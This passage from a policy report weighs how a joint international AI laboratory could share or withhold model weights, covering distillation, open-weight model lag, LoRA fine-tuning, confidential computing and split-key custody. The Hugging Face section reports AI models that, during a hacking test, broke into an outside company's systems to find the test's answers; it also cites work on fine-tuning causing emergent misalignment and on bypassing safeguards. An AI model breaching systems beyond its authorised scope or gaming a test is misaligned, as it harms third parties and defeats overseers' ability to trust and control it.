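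The companies also have capable researchers and large amounts of their own data, so it is harder to tell how much of their progress came from distillation. But the evidence shows that some of a model's abilities can be copied even when its weights stay on the host's computers. Hosts respond by limiting request rates, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcing their terms of service, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defences against distillation as still at an early stage.

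A joint laboratory would find it harder than a company to spot distillation by its own customers. B's ministries might send millions of legitimate requests a day, so a large volume would not look suspicious. The laboratory would have to examine the contents of the requests, which members may have forbidden. It might even allow some distillation so that members could have small models for offline use. Either way, the student model consists of weights on B's computers, and the laboratory cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall A's copy. The laboratory's protection is that the student is usually weaker than the teacher.

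Several of the outside companies that the agencies name, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of some of their models. If distillation helps these companies catch up, it also improves the models that any departing state can download.

### How far behind is the best free model?

A state's outside option is the best AI it could use if it were not a member. For most states this includes open-weight models, which anyone may download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

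The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because nobody released a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at launch. Raschka finds a lag of 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. A government that would not trust a Chinese model with its tax records, or whose allies objected to its using one, might therefore have an outside option closer to six months behind than three.

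The lag also depends on the task. For cybersecurity, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

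In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests and found a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

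Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. If so, a ministry that switched to an open-weight model might see a larger drop in quality than it expected from the published scores.

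Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. It finds a lag of 4.4 months, which means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla considers either kind good enough for work that would take a person less than eight hours. Much of a tax office's work is of this sort, so a lag of a few months may matter very little there, though it would matter more to a national laboratory or a cyber defence agency.

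All these figures measure the distance to closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A joint laboratory's lead could likewise be larger than these gaps if it gave its members models that nobody else has seen. The lead could also be smaller, since a new laboratory might spend its first years behind the leading companies. If its model were no better than the best open-weight one, a member could leave without losing any capability.

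### What A's copy is worth after leaving

A and B both lose the laboratory's future models, so the value of withholding weights is how much worse off B is than A. A simple calculation, original to this report and purely illustrative, gives a sense of the size of this difference.

Let *c* be a state's loss from being one month behind the laboratory for one month. Let *g* be how many months the best open-weight model is behind the laboratory. A and B leave on the same day, when A's copy is the laboratory's newest model.

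B switches to the best open-weight model immediately. It then stays *g* months behind the laboratory, because the laboratory and the open-weight developers improve at the same pace. B loses *cg* every month, or 36*cg* over three years.

A starts level with the laboratory, and its copy falls one month further behind each month. After *g* months the best open-weight model has caught up with the copy, so A switches to it and from then on loses as much per month as B. Over those first *g* months A's lag averages *g*/2, half of B's, so the copy saves A *c* × *g* × *g*/2, or *cg*²/2. This is *g*/72 of B's loss over 36 months.

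| Lag of open-weight models behind the laboratory | B's loss over 36 months | What the copy saves A | Saving as a share of B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 108*c* | 4.5*c* | 4% |
| 6.5 months | 234*c* | 21*c* | 9% |
| 24 months | 864*c* | 288*c* | 33% |

The first row roughly matches Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model, and the second is the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity. The third is hypothetical and describes a laboratory with a very large lead. Withholding the weights adds much to a departing state's loss only in a case like the third. With a lag of three months, A suffers 96% of B's loss even though it has kept the model, because nearly all of the damage comes from missing later models. The loss that keeping a copy prevents grows with the square of the lag, so a lag eight times as long makes the copy 64 times as valuable.

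The share of the loss that the copy saves also depends on how far ahead a government looks. Over 12 months instead of 36, the share is 12.5% with a lag of three months, 27% with a lag of 6.5 months and 75% with a lag of 24 months. A government that faces an election within the year might see a bigger difference between A's position and B's than the table shows.

The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same. The newsletter Interconnects expects roughly this, arguing that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. Both states would lose less if the gap closed, and A's copy would stay useful for longer if the gap widened after they left.

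A more doubtful assumption is that B can switch overnight without disruption. Suppose the disruption harms B as much as six months of being behind, while A avoids it because it can choose when to switch. With a lag of three months, B's total loss rises from 108*c* to 126*c*, and the copy now saves A 22.5*c*, or 18% of B's loss. Most of that saving comes from having time to prepare. A hosted member with a long notice period, or one that had kept a second system ready, could get much of the same benefit without holding the weights.

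B may also have a better alternative than an open-weight model. If the laboratory is about level with the leading companies, B could buy access to one of their models and hardly fall behind. It would then depend on a different host, and companies' services can also stop, as the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

A needs chips to run its copy, and without them the copy saves it nothing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model at the time, would cost at least $256,000, not including servers. That pays for one running copy, and a national service would need many. The owner gets stable access to a version that doesn't change and doesn't depend on an outside provider. B will need chips for its open-weight model too, but it can rent them or pay any of the companies that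 offer such models as a service. A is less free to do this, because it would have to give the laboratory's weights to the company that ran them.

The calculation also treats A's copy as frozen, but A could fine-tune it for its own needs, which might keep it ahead of the open-weight models for some time after month *g*.

Distillation helps B. If B leaves with a distilled model that is *d* months behind the laboratory, the same reasoning implies that B saves *c*(*g* − *d*)²/2. If open-weight models trail by 24 months and B's distilled model by 12, B saves 72*c*, a quarter of what A saves with the real weights. So even a fairly good distilled model would leave most of the deterrent in place, provided the laboratory was far ahead to begin with.

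The largest omission from *c* is harm to security, since A's copy might end up with criminals or a hostile army. Such harm can be serious even when the laboratory's lead is short. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic announced it. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Project Glasswing's defenders had used those five months to find and report flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. A lead of that length would do little to keep a member from leaving, but a laboratory could still have good reason to protect it.

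## Can members adapt a model whose weights they do not hold?

Even while both are members, A's engineers can change its copy of the model in any way they know how, but B can make only the changes that the laboratory's service allows. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that few countries could build a frontier model themselves, and that governments around the world ask for help adapting the best available AI to their own needs. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum.

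How much B loses by not holding the weights depends on how it needs to adapt the model. The simplest method is prompting, in which B's software adds instructions to each request, such as what tone to use. With document retrieval, the software searches B's own files and sends relevant passages along with the question. Both methods leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples, which the laboratory can do on B's behalf. A state that holds the weights can use all three methods without asking anyone, and can also run the model on a network with no outside connection.

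### What governments want to adapt

For legal work, retrieval is usually the best method even for a state that has the weights. Parliaments keep amending statutes, and a model trained on last year's tax code may keep citing it. Retrieval software looks up the current text instead, and officials can check the passage behind each answer.

Hospitals can also do a lot with retrieval, because a doctor's question is normally about one patient and the software can send that patient's notes with the question. Fine-tuning might help with local abbreviations or billing codes. Confidentiality is the harder problem, and it arises with every hosted method, because a prompt containing a patient's notes exposes them to the host just as a training file would.

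The work needed to adapt a model to a national language depends on how well the model handles that language. If the model already writes good Estonian, a prompt or light fine-tuning can fix the tone and the official terminology. A model that can barely use the language needs training on a very large body of text, in a process much like its original training.

Some governments also want to change what the model says about politics. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a plan to adapt ChatGPT to the Arabic dialect and laws of the United Arab Emirates. It cites a Semafor report in which someone involved said that one goal was a chatbot whose political line matched the monarchy's. OpenAI's published policy allows localisation to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and requires ChatGPT to tell users when it leaves something out for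 legal reasons. A joint laboratory would need its own policy, which its members might find hard to agree on. A member that held the weights could ignore that policy on its own computers.

Classified work often takes place on networks that governments keep off the internet, so B's defence ministry could not reach the laboratory's servers from them. It would need a model on its own premises, perhaps one that a licensed national host ran under the laboratory's conditions. For defensive security, the hosted model may well have the necessary skills, but the host may not let a defender use them.

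### How a host fine-tunes a model for a member

Say B's tax office wants replies in its house style. It uploads several thousand letters from taxpayers, each paired with an experienced official's reply. The laboratory trains the model on these pairs much as it did originally, except that only the adapter's added weights change.

When training ends, the laboratory stores the adapter under B's account. The tax office names the adapter in its later requests, and the server combines it with the base model (the model before fine-tuning) to write each reply.

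The leading method of making adapters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *P* and *Q*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}PQ$$

If *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns, then *P* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *Q* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, sets the size of the adapter, and *α* is a constant that scales its effect. Engineers usually call the thin matrices *B* and *A*, but those names could be confused with the two states. *P* starts filled with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts only *P* and *Q*.

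A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67,108,864 weights. At rank 32, *P* and *Q* have 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 weights each, or 524,288 together, which is 1/128 of the number in the original matrix. The count for a whole model is the sum over all the matrices the adapter covers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives 700 million weights for a rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. A rank-32 adapter has an eighth as many, about 88 million, and takes roughly 175 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

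LoRA is convenient for a host with many customers. Because the base model stays the same, one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. The laboratory would not need a separate copy of the model for every ministry.

A basic service accepts a file of examples and produces a tuned model. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. According to the company's *Tinker* documentation, the customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer and calls a few functions on the company's machines. The forward_backward function uses the customer's data and measure of error to calculate how the adapter should change, and optim_step makes the change. The sample function generates answers from the tuned model, and save_state saves progress.

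A member with this kind of access could design its own training method. For example, it could have the model attempt thousands of tax cases and reward correct answers, while keeping the program that marks the answers on its own computers.

None of these functions requires the customer to hold the weights, so a laboratory could offer them for a closed model. Tinker also lets customers download their tuned versions, and its base models are open-weight. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* exclude the company's own models from download unless it agrees otherwise in writing, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company's first model, Inkling, is open-weight too. A customer who leaves Tinker can therefore take a working model with them, which B could not do.

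### How much an adapter can learn

With modest amounts of data, LoRA does nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. Both methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and receives a score, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

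The company's explanation is that scores contain little information. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields about 320,000 bits if each attempt gives one bit. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, far more than it needs to store that much information.

In a later study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four sets of real customer data, using 5,000 examples each time. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. They measured how well the models predicted the desired text, which is only a rough guide to the quality of the models' work. Commercial interests may also have influenced this evidence, since Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA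 training and O'Neill and colleagues work for Baseten, which tunes models for customers.

LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when there is a great deal to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for learning to follow instructions, but not for continued pretraining, in which the model trains further on a large body of text. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. A model tuned with LoRA and one tuned in full may therefore score the same on one task but behave differently on others.

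Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* suggests, as a very rough rule for learning from examples, that the adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text the model must learn to produce. If the tax office had 100,000 replies of 500 tokens each, those 50 million tokens would fit in the 88-million-weight adapter. A national library's collection of 10 billion tokens would need an adapter more than 100 times as large. Bigger models have room for bigger adapters, and O'Neill and colleagues trained a 2.6-billion-weight adapter for a model with about 30 billion weights. But LoRA is least suited to tasks like teaching a model a language it hardly knows.

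B could still get a model fluent in its language without holding the weights. The laboratory could fully fine-tune a copy for B and host it, although this would tie up enough chips to run an extra model. Or B could contribute its texts to the training of the next base model, which would make a model fluent in the language available to every user. In either case B would have to persuade the laboratory. A could start full fine-tuning without permission, but would need about ten times as many chips as it needs to run the model.

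### What hosting cannot provide

B can't use a hosted model when its connection fails, or on a network with no outside connection. It can't keep its data entirely from the host either, because the laboratory's chips have to process the letters to run the model on them or tune it with them. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data from a machine's operator, might reduce that exposure. B also has to accept the host's decisions about which requests to refuse and how long to support a tuned model.

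Even a customer in good standing can lose a tuned model. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will work only until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027, three months after OpenAI gave notice.

Other companies still offer hosted tuning. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced an expansion of the service, and Tessl, a software company, says customers can still tune some Google and Anthropic models through cloud services. But B's tax office would have to train a new adapter whenever the laboratory retired a base model, while A could keep its old tuned model running for years.

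An adapter is of little use to B after it leaves, because *P* and *Q* in the LoRA formula are corrections to one particular *W* and make no sense when added to a different model. The adapter would work again only with the same base model, for instance if A let B use its copy. Otherwise B would have to train a new adapter for an open-weight model from the original letters and replies. If B has also kept a set of test letters, it can measure how much worse the replacement is.

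### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed how a host's refusals can hinder legitimate work. Hugging Face runs a widely used public library of AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help them work out what had happened.

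Hugging Face's staff first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers. With AI, they finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

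Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and they broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The defenders, however, ran into the full safeguards of commercial services.

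OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the providers' real failure was being unable to verify who was asking. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for this kind of verification, suggests that a provider could make a narrow exception once it knew the logs came from the customer's own systems. OpenAI did something similar after the attack by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access.

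A joint laboratory could accommodate cyber defenders more easily than a company with millions of customers could. It could approve each member's cyber defence agency in advance and agree on who could lift a refusal at any hour. It might still refuse some requests, and an attack might take down the laboratory or the connection to it.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. B could follow that advice without the laboratory's weights, since Hugging Face managed with a model that anyone can download. B's defenders could keep such a model in reserve and use the laboratory's better model for everyday work.

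### Why the laboratory would want to inspect fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe, whether or not the customer intends it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two effects from earlier research. A tuned model may comply with harmful requests it would have refused before, and training on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment can occur even with a rank-1 adapter, and researchers still disagree about its cause. According to *DataShield* (2026), even entirely harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards.

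It is less clear how often the broader problem occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. However, it was worse in larger models, which is a concern because the laboratory's model would probably be among the largest. The models usually learned the intended task before their behaviour deteriorated, so stopping the training early prevented the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task.

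These findings give the laboratory a good reason to check B's fine-tuning, but it does not need to read all of B's data to do so. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends that providers give customers access to intermediate versions of a tuned model and tools for monitoring its behaviour. The laboratory could run its own safety tests on those versions and refuse to host an adapter that failed.

Tests can miss bad behaviour that appears only in response to unusual prompts, so the laboratory might want to screen the data as well. Software could do this first, and a person could then look only at the examples it flagged. The laboratory could not make these checks on A's copy unless A allowed them.

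### Terms for data, adapters and export

Members will want to limit what the laboratory sees and keeps, and a scheme for companies offers one possible approach. Anthropic began storing customers' data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

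This would suit a hospital that could not let outsiders read patients' notes. It works less well if the suspect is a member government, because a warning about a secret weapons project would go to the government running it. To address this, the members could also send an independent inspector a short notice giving the type and seriousness of the suspected misuse but not the text. They would have to agree on when the inspector could ask to see more.

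Under Thinking Machines Lab's commercial terms, customers own their datasets, and the company promises not to train its models on them. The company keeps ownership of its models but claims no ownership of the changes customers make to them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise treat data supplied for fine-tuning as the customer's content.

Owning the adapter would matter to B mainly because B could then stop others from using it. The laboratory still has the base model after B leaves, so it could keep running B's tuned version, which might reveal details from the tax letters used to train it. The agreement should therefore forbid the laboratory from using or keeping a former member's adapters, even though B could not confirm that the laboratory had deleted them.

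B will also want its data back. Thinking Machines Lab promises reasonable efforts to let customers download their content for 30 days after a contract ends, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. That exception would be a mistake in a joint laboratory, because a member accused of a breach might lose its records while still contesting the accusation, and withholding a state's own tax letters would not make anyone safer. The laboratory could let members download their data at any time, and members would be wise to keep copies from the start.

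Training data written by the laboratory's model is harder to deal with. Ministries might use the model to draft thousands of example replies, and a large enough collection would help B distil the model after leaving the laboratory. The members could agree that a departing state may take everything its own staff wrote or corrected, but only a limited amount of the model's text. But B would already have received most of that text through ordinary use, so the laboratory would have little chance of enforcing the limit.

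## Can the weights be kept beyond the control of any one state?

Hosted access lets whoever runs the laboratory's computers cut off everyone else, while weight transfer lets every member keep the model after leaving the laboratory. Some arrangements try to avoid both outcomes. The laboratory could give members locked copies that stop working unless it keeps approving them. It could encrypt the weights and divide the key among the members, so that no government could unlock them alone. Or it could keep the computers in a state or body meant to be independent of the main members.

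A government comparing these options would want to know who could copy the weights, who could stop the service, and what a departing state could seize. The second row of the table uses the numbers from Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, the proposal with nine founding countries.

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could stop the service | What a departing state could seize |
|---|---|---|---|
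| Locked national copies | The laboratory, and any host that breaks the lock | The laboratory, for every host; each host's government, for its own country | Its own machines and an encrypted file |
| Split-key custody | Any six founders, and perhaps whoever controls a building where the model is running | The state where the computers are; any four founders, once the model needs unlocking again; anyone with a kill switch | Data centres on its territory, an encrypted file and one share of the key |
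| Neutral custody | The operator, and perhaps the host state | The operator, the host state, and suppliers of chips and power | Nothing, unless it is the host state |

### How a locked national copy would work

A licensed national host, as in Belfield's Option 2, runs a copy of the model in its own country. To lock that copy, the laboratory would first encrypt the file, scrambling it with a long secret number called a key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that does this for model weights. The format is designed to protect the weights from an attacker who has the whole file but not the key, and it relies on a trustworthy service to hand out keys. The laboratory could send such a file to A on an ordinary drive.

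But A's machines need the key at some point to run the model, because chips cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to let a machine use a key without revealing it to the machine's owner. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts that area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that the operator can then run a model without being able to read or alter it.

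The laboratory also has to know that A's machine is protected. Remote attestation lets a chip prove to someone far away what software it is running. When A's host switches on the server, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered a single line. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for and sends the result to the laboratory. The AI chips send their own signed report. The laboratory checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open. A's ministries can then use the model without their requests leaving the country.

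The approved software can also enforce a licence. It might run for 30 days and then erase the key unless the laboratory has sent a signed renewal. The software would need a protected timer, because A could set the machine's ordinary clock back. Each renewal request should also contain a new random number for the laboratory to sign, so that A could not reuse an old reply. If A left the laboratory, the renewals would stop, and within 30 days the software would erase the key, leaving A unable to read its copy of the weights.

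The length of the licence determines how quickly the laboratory can withdraw the model and how long A can keep using it without the laboratory. A 30-day licence would let A keep using the model through a broken cable or a short political quarrel. A courier could take renewals to a defence network with no outside connection. With a one-day licence, A would be almost as exposed to a sudden cutoff as B, the member with hosted access. A long licence has an advantage over a notice period in a treaty, because the laboratory could ignore the notice period but could not easily shorten a licence that A's machine already held.

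Such a licence covers only the laboratory's model, so after it expired, A could still run an open-weight model on the same machines. If the licence were built into the chips, as with the component Belfield describes, its expiry would stop them from running anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing of this kind as worth pursuing now, because more ambitious hardware controls are still only concepts.

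### What confidential computing costs

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid ran several models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, first with the protection on and then with it off, changing nothing else. Protected models answered about 1% to 3% more slowly when engineers had configured the software well, and 30% to 40% more slowly when they had not. Training was 10% to 13% slower, which would matter to a national host that wanted to fine-tune its copy.

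Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the server has 1,464 gigabytes. That is enough for a trillion weights at one byte each. A larger model would need several servers working together. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that setup, and they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They measured only the technology's speed and assumed it was secure.

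*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100, the previous generation, encrypts neither the chip's own memory nor the direct links between chips. It says the next generation encrypts both, and Asad and Grunseid say the same of the B200. However, *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone who can probe the hardware may recover readable weights from a chip's memory even with confidential computing switched on. A laboratory should pay specialists to attack the exact machines it plans to send abroad, rather than rely on the manufacturer's documents to settle this disagreement.

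### When the owner attacks the machine

Hardware encryption is weakest against whoever physically holds the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use an interposer, a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory. Identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. With TEE.fail, an attacker records the traffic to and from memory and works out secrets from such patterns. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to one physical location and exploits the overlap. Manufacturers would have to change the encryption hardware inside the processor to fix the problem.

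SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can also extract the keys that sign attestation reports, and that an attacker can use them to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing as well. With these keys, A could make an unprotected server pass as a protected one. The laboratory would find the signature valid and send the decryption key for the locked copy, and A would have the readable weights. A could do this secretly while it was still a member and collect each new model as it arrived. The laboratory could stop accepting the stolen signing key, but only if it noticed the theft.

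*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so a tightly guarded data centre resists them better. That is reassuring for a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, but with a national host, the guards may work for the government that the lock is supposed to stop. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's technology, says the security model trusts the hardware's physical host not to attack it, even though it distrusts the host's software. The primer treats the recent attacks as confirmation that the design should not promise protection against physical attacks, but adds that AMD has begun to narrow this exception.

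The laboratory could put its own guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals in A's data centre. Inspectors would be more likely to find an interposer than a hidden copy of the weights, because an interposer is attached to a machine whose location they know. A could expel the inspectors when it left the laboratory, but they would need only enough warning to shut down the machines, which would erase the key from memory. The arrangement might therefore work reasonably well against a government that wanted to avoid an open breach, but a surprise raid on running machines would be harder to defeat.

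Better hardware may eventually help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. The respondents want engineers to design and build this module, so no laboratory can order one yet.

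*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. The device could encrypt any weights before they left it, perhaps so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. A departing state could then move the file but not run it on chips it chose itself. According to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security.

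Members would also have to trust whoever designed the enclosure. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers establishing trust in an existing design, collaborating on a new one, and using redundant or adversarial designs. With redundant designs, two processors from rival manufacturers might both have to approve an action, so a back door in one would not be enough to authorize it.

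### Dividing the key

Split-key custody addresses a different worry, that the laboratory or its host country will misuse the weights. Forethought's proposal would require two-thirds of the founders to agree before the weights could be decrypted. The practical way to do this is to keep the encrypted file whole and divide the key, which is short.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now called threshold secret sharing, for dividing a key so that a chosen number of shares recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, if the key is 7 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it, the key can be encoded as a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three governments receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the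 axis at 7. One government alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

To require six shares, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5 \pmod p$$

Here *s* is the key and *a*₁ to *a*₅ are random numbers. The last term means the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime *p*, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Even to someone with five shares, every possible key remains equally likely.

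Unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the nine founders, which is six. If four refuse, only five are left, so any four can block it. In general, if unlocking takes *t* of *n* holders, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can block it.

On Forethought's list of founders, the five members of the Five Eyes alliance are one short of the six needed to unlock the weights, and the four chip-industry countries are just enough to block an unlock. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, so the other founders could have the technical means to unlock the weights without it. They would not have the legal right, because releasing the weights takes a two-thirds majority and the United States would have 52% of the votes.

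### When a key holder leaves

If the Netherlands left, its share would still work, so the remaining founders would want to issue new ones. They would also need to apply the two-thirds rule to a smaller group:

| Founders left | Needed to unlock, with new shares | Able to block, with new shares | Able to block, with the old shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
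| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | They cannot unlock the weights themselves |

The last column assumes that states that have left refuse to help. After one departure, unlocking the model still takes six founders, because two-thirds of eight is more than five, but three founders can now block it instead of four. If the founders never reissued the shares, three departures would give every remaining founder a veto. After a fourth, the remaining five would need a former member's help to unlock the model.

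The governments can issue new shares without ever assembling the key. In the small example, they add a second random line that passes through zero, such as *y* = 5*x*. The sum is *y* = 7 + 8*x*, which crosses the axis at the same key, and the new shares are 15, 23 and 31. If a departed government combined its old share of 10 with the second government's new share of 23, the line through them would cross the axis at −3, which is the wrong key. A related procedure can change the number of shares needed to recover the key.

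However, old shares still work together. The Netherlands could open an old copy of the encrypted file if five other founders had kept their old shares, or if spies had stolen them. The founders cannot prove to one another that they have erased their old shares. New models are easier to protect, because the laboratory would encrypt each one with a new key and give the Netherlands no share of it.

### A running model is an unlocked model

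Splitting the key protects a stored file well, but a service has to keep the weights ready for use. Once six founders have unlocked the model, it may run for months without their permission again, with the weights in the memory of chips in some state's territory. If the American government took over one of the project's data centres in the United States while the model was running, the split key would not stop it from copying the weights. The weights are also exposed during training, which produces them in readable form before anyone can encrypt them.

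The founders could reduce this risk by combining the split key with confidential computing. Each would check a machine's attestation report for itself and send its share only to the protected area, which would assemble the key where no one could see it. An American official who entered the building would then also have to defeat the hardware's protections. But the founders would be relying on signatures from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are American companies that Washington could pressure. The combination therefore protects much better against thieves, or a small founder with a data centre, than against the United States, the state Forethought most wants to restrain.

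Cryptography offers a way to avoid assembling the weights. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) discusses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute something together while keeping their inputs secret from one another. The paper suggests that groups could use such tools to govern a shared model, so that sensitive research would go ahead only when several parties approved.

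The difficulty is the number of messages. If a model has 100 layers and each requires just one 0.15-second exchange between data centres on different continents, each token would take 15 seconds, and a 500-token letter from B's tax office would take more than two hours. Real protocols need many more exchanges. Putting the machines side by side would remove most of the delay, but it would also put all the shares within reach of one government.

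Split keys are therefore most useful for backups. The laboratory could keep encrypted copies in every founding country without giving any of them a usable model, and if a disaster destroyed the main site, six founders together could restore the model. The founders could also require a new unlocking every month to limit how long one government had the weights to itself, but that government could easily copy the weights within a month.

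### Kill switches

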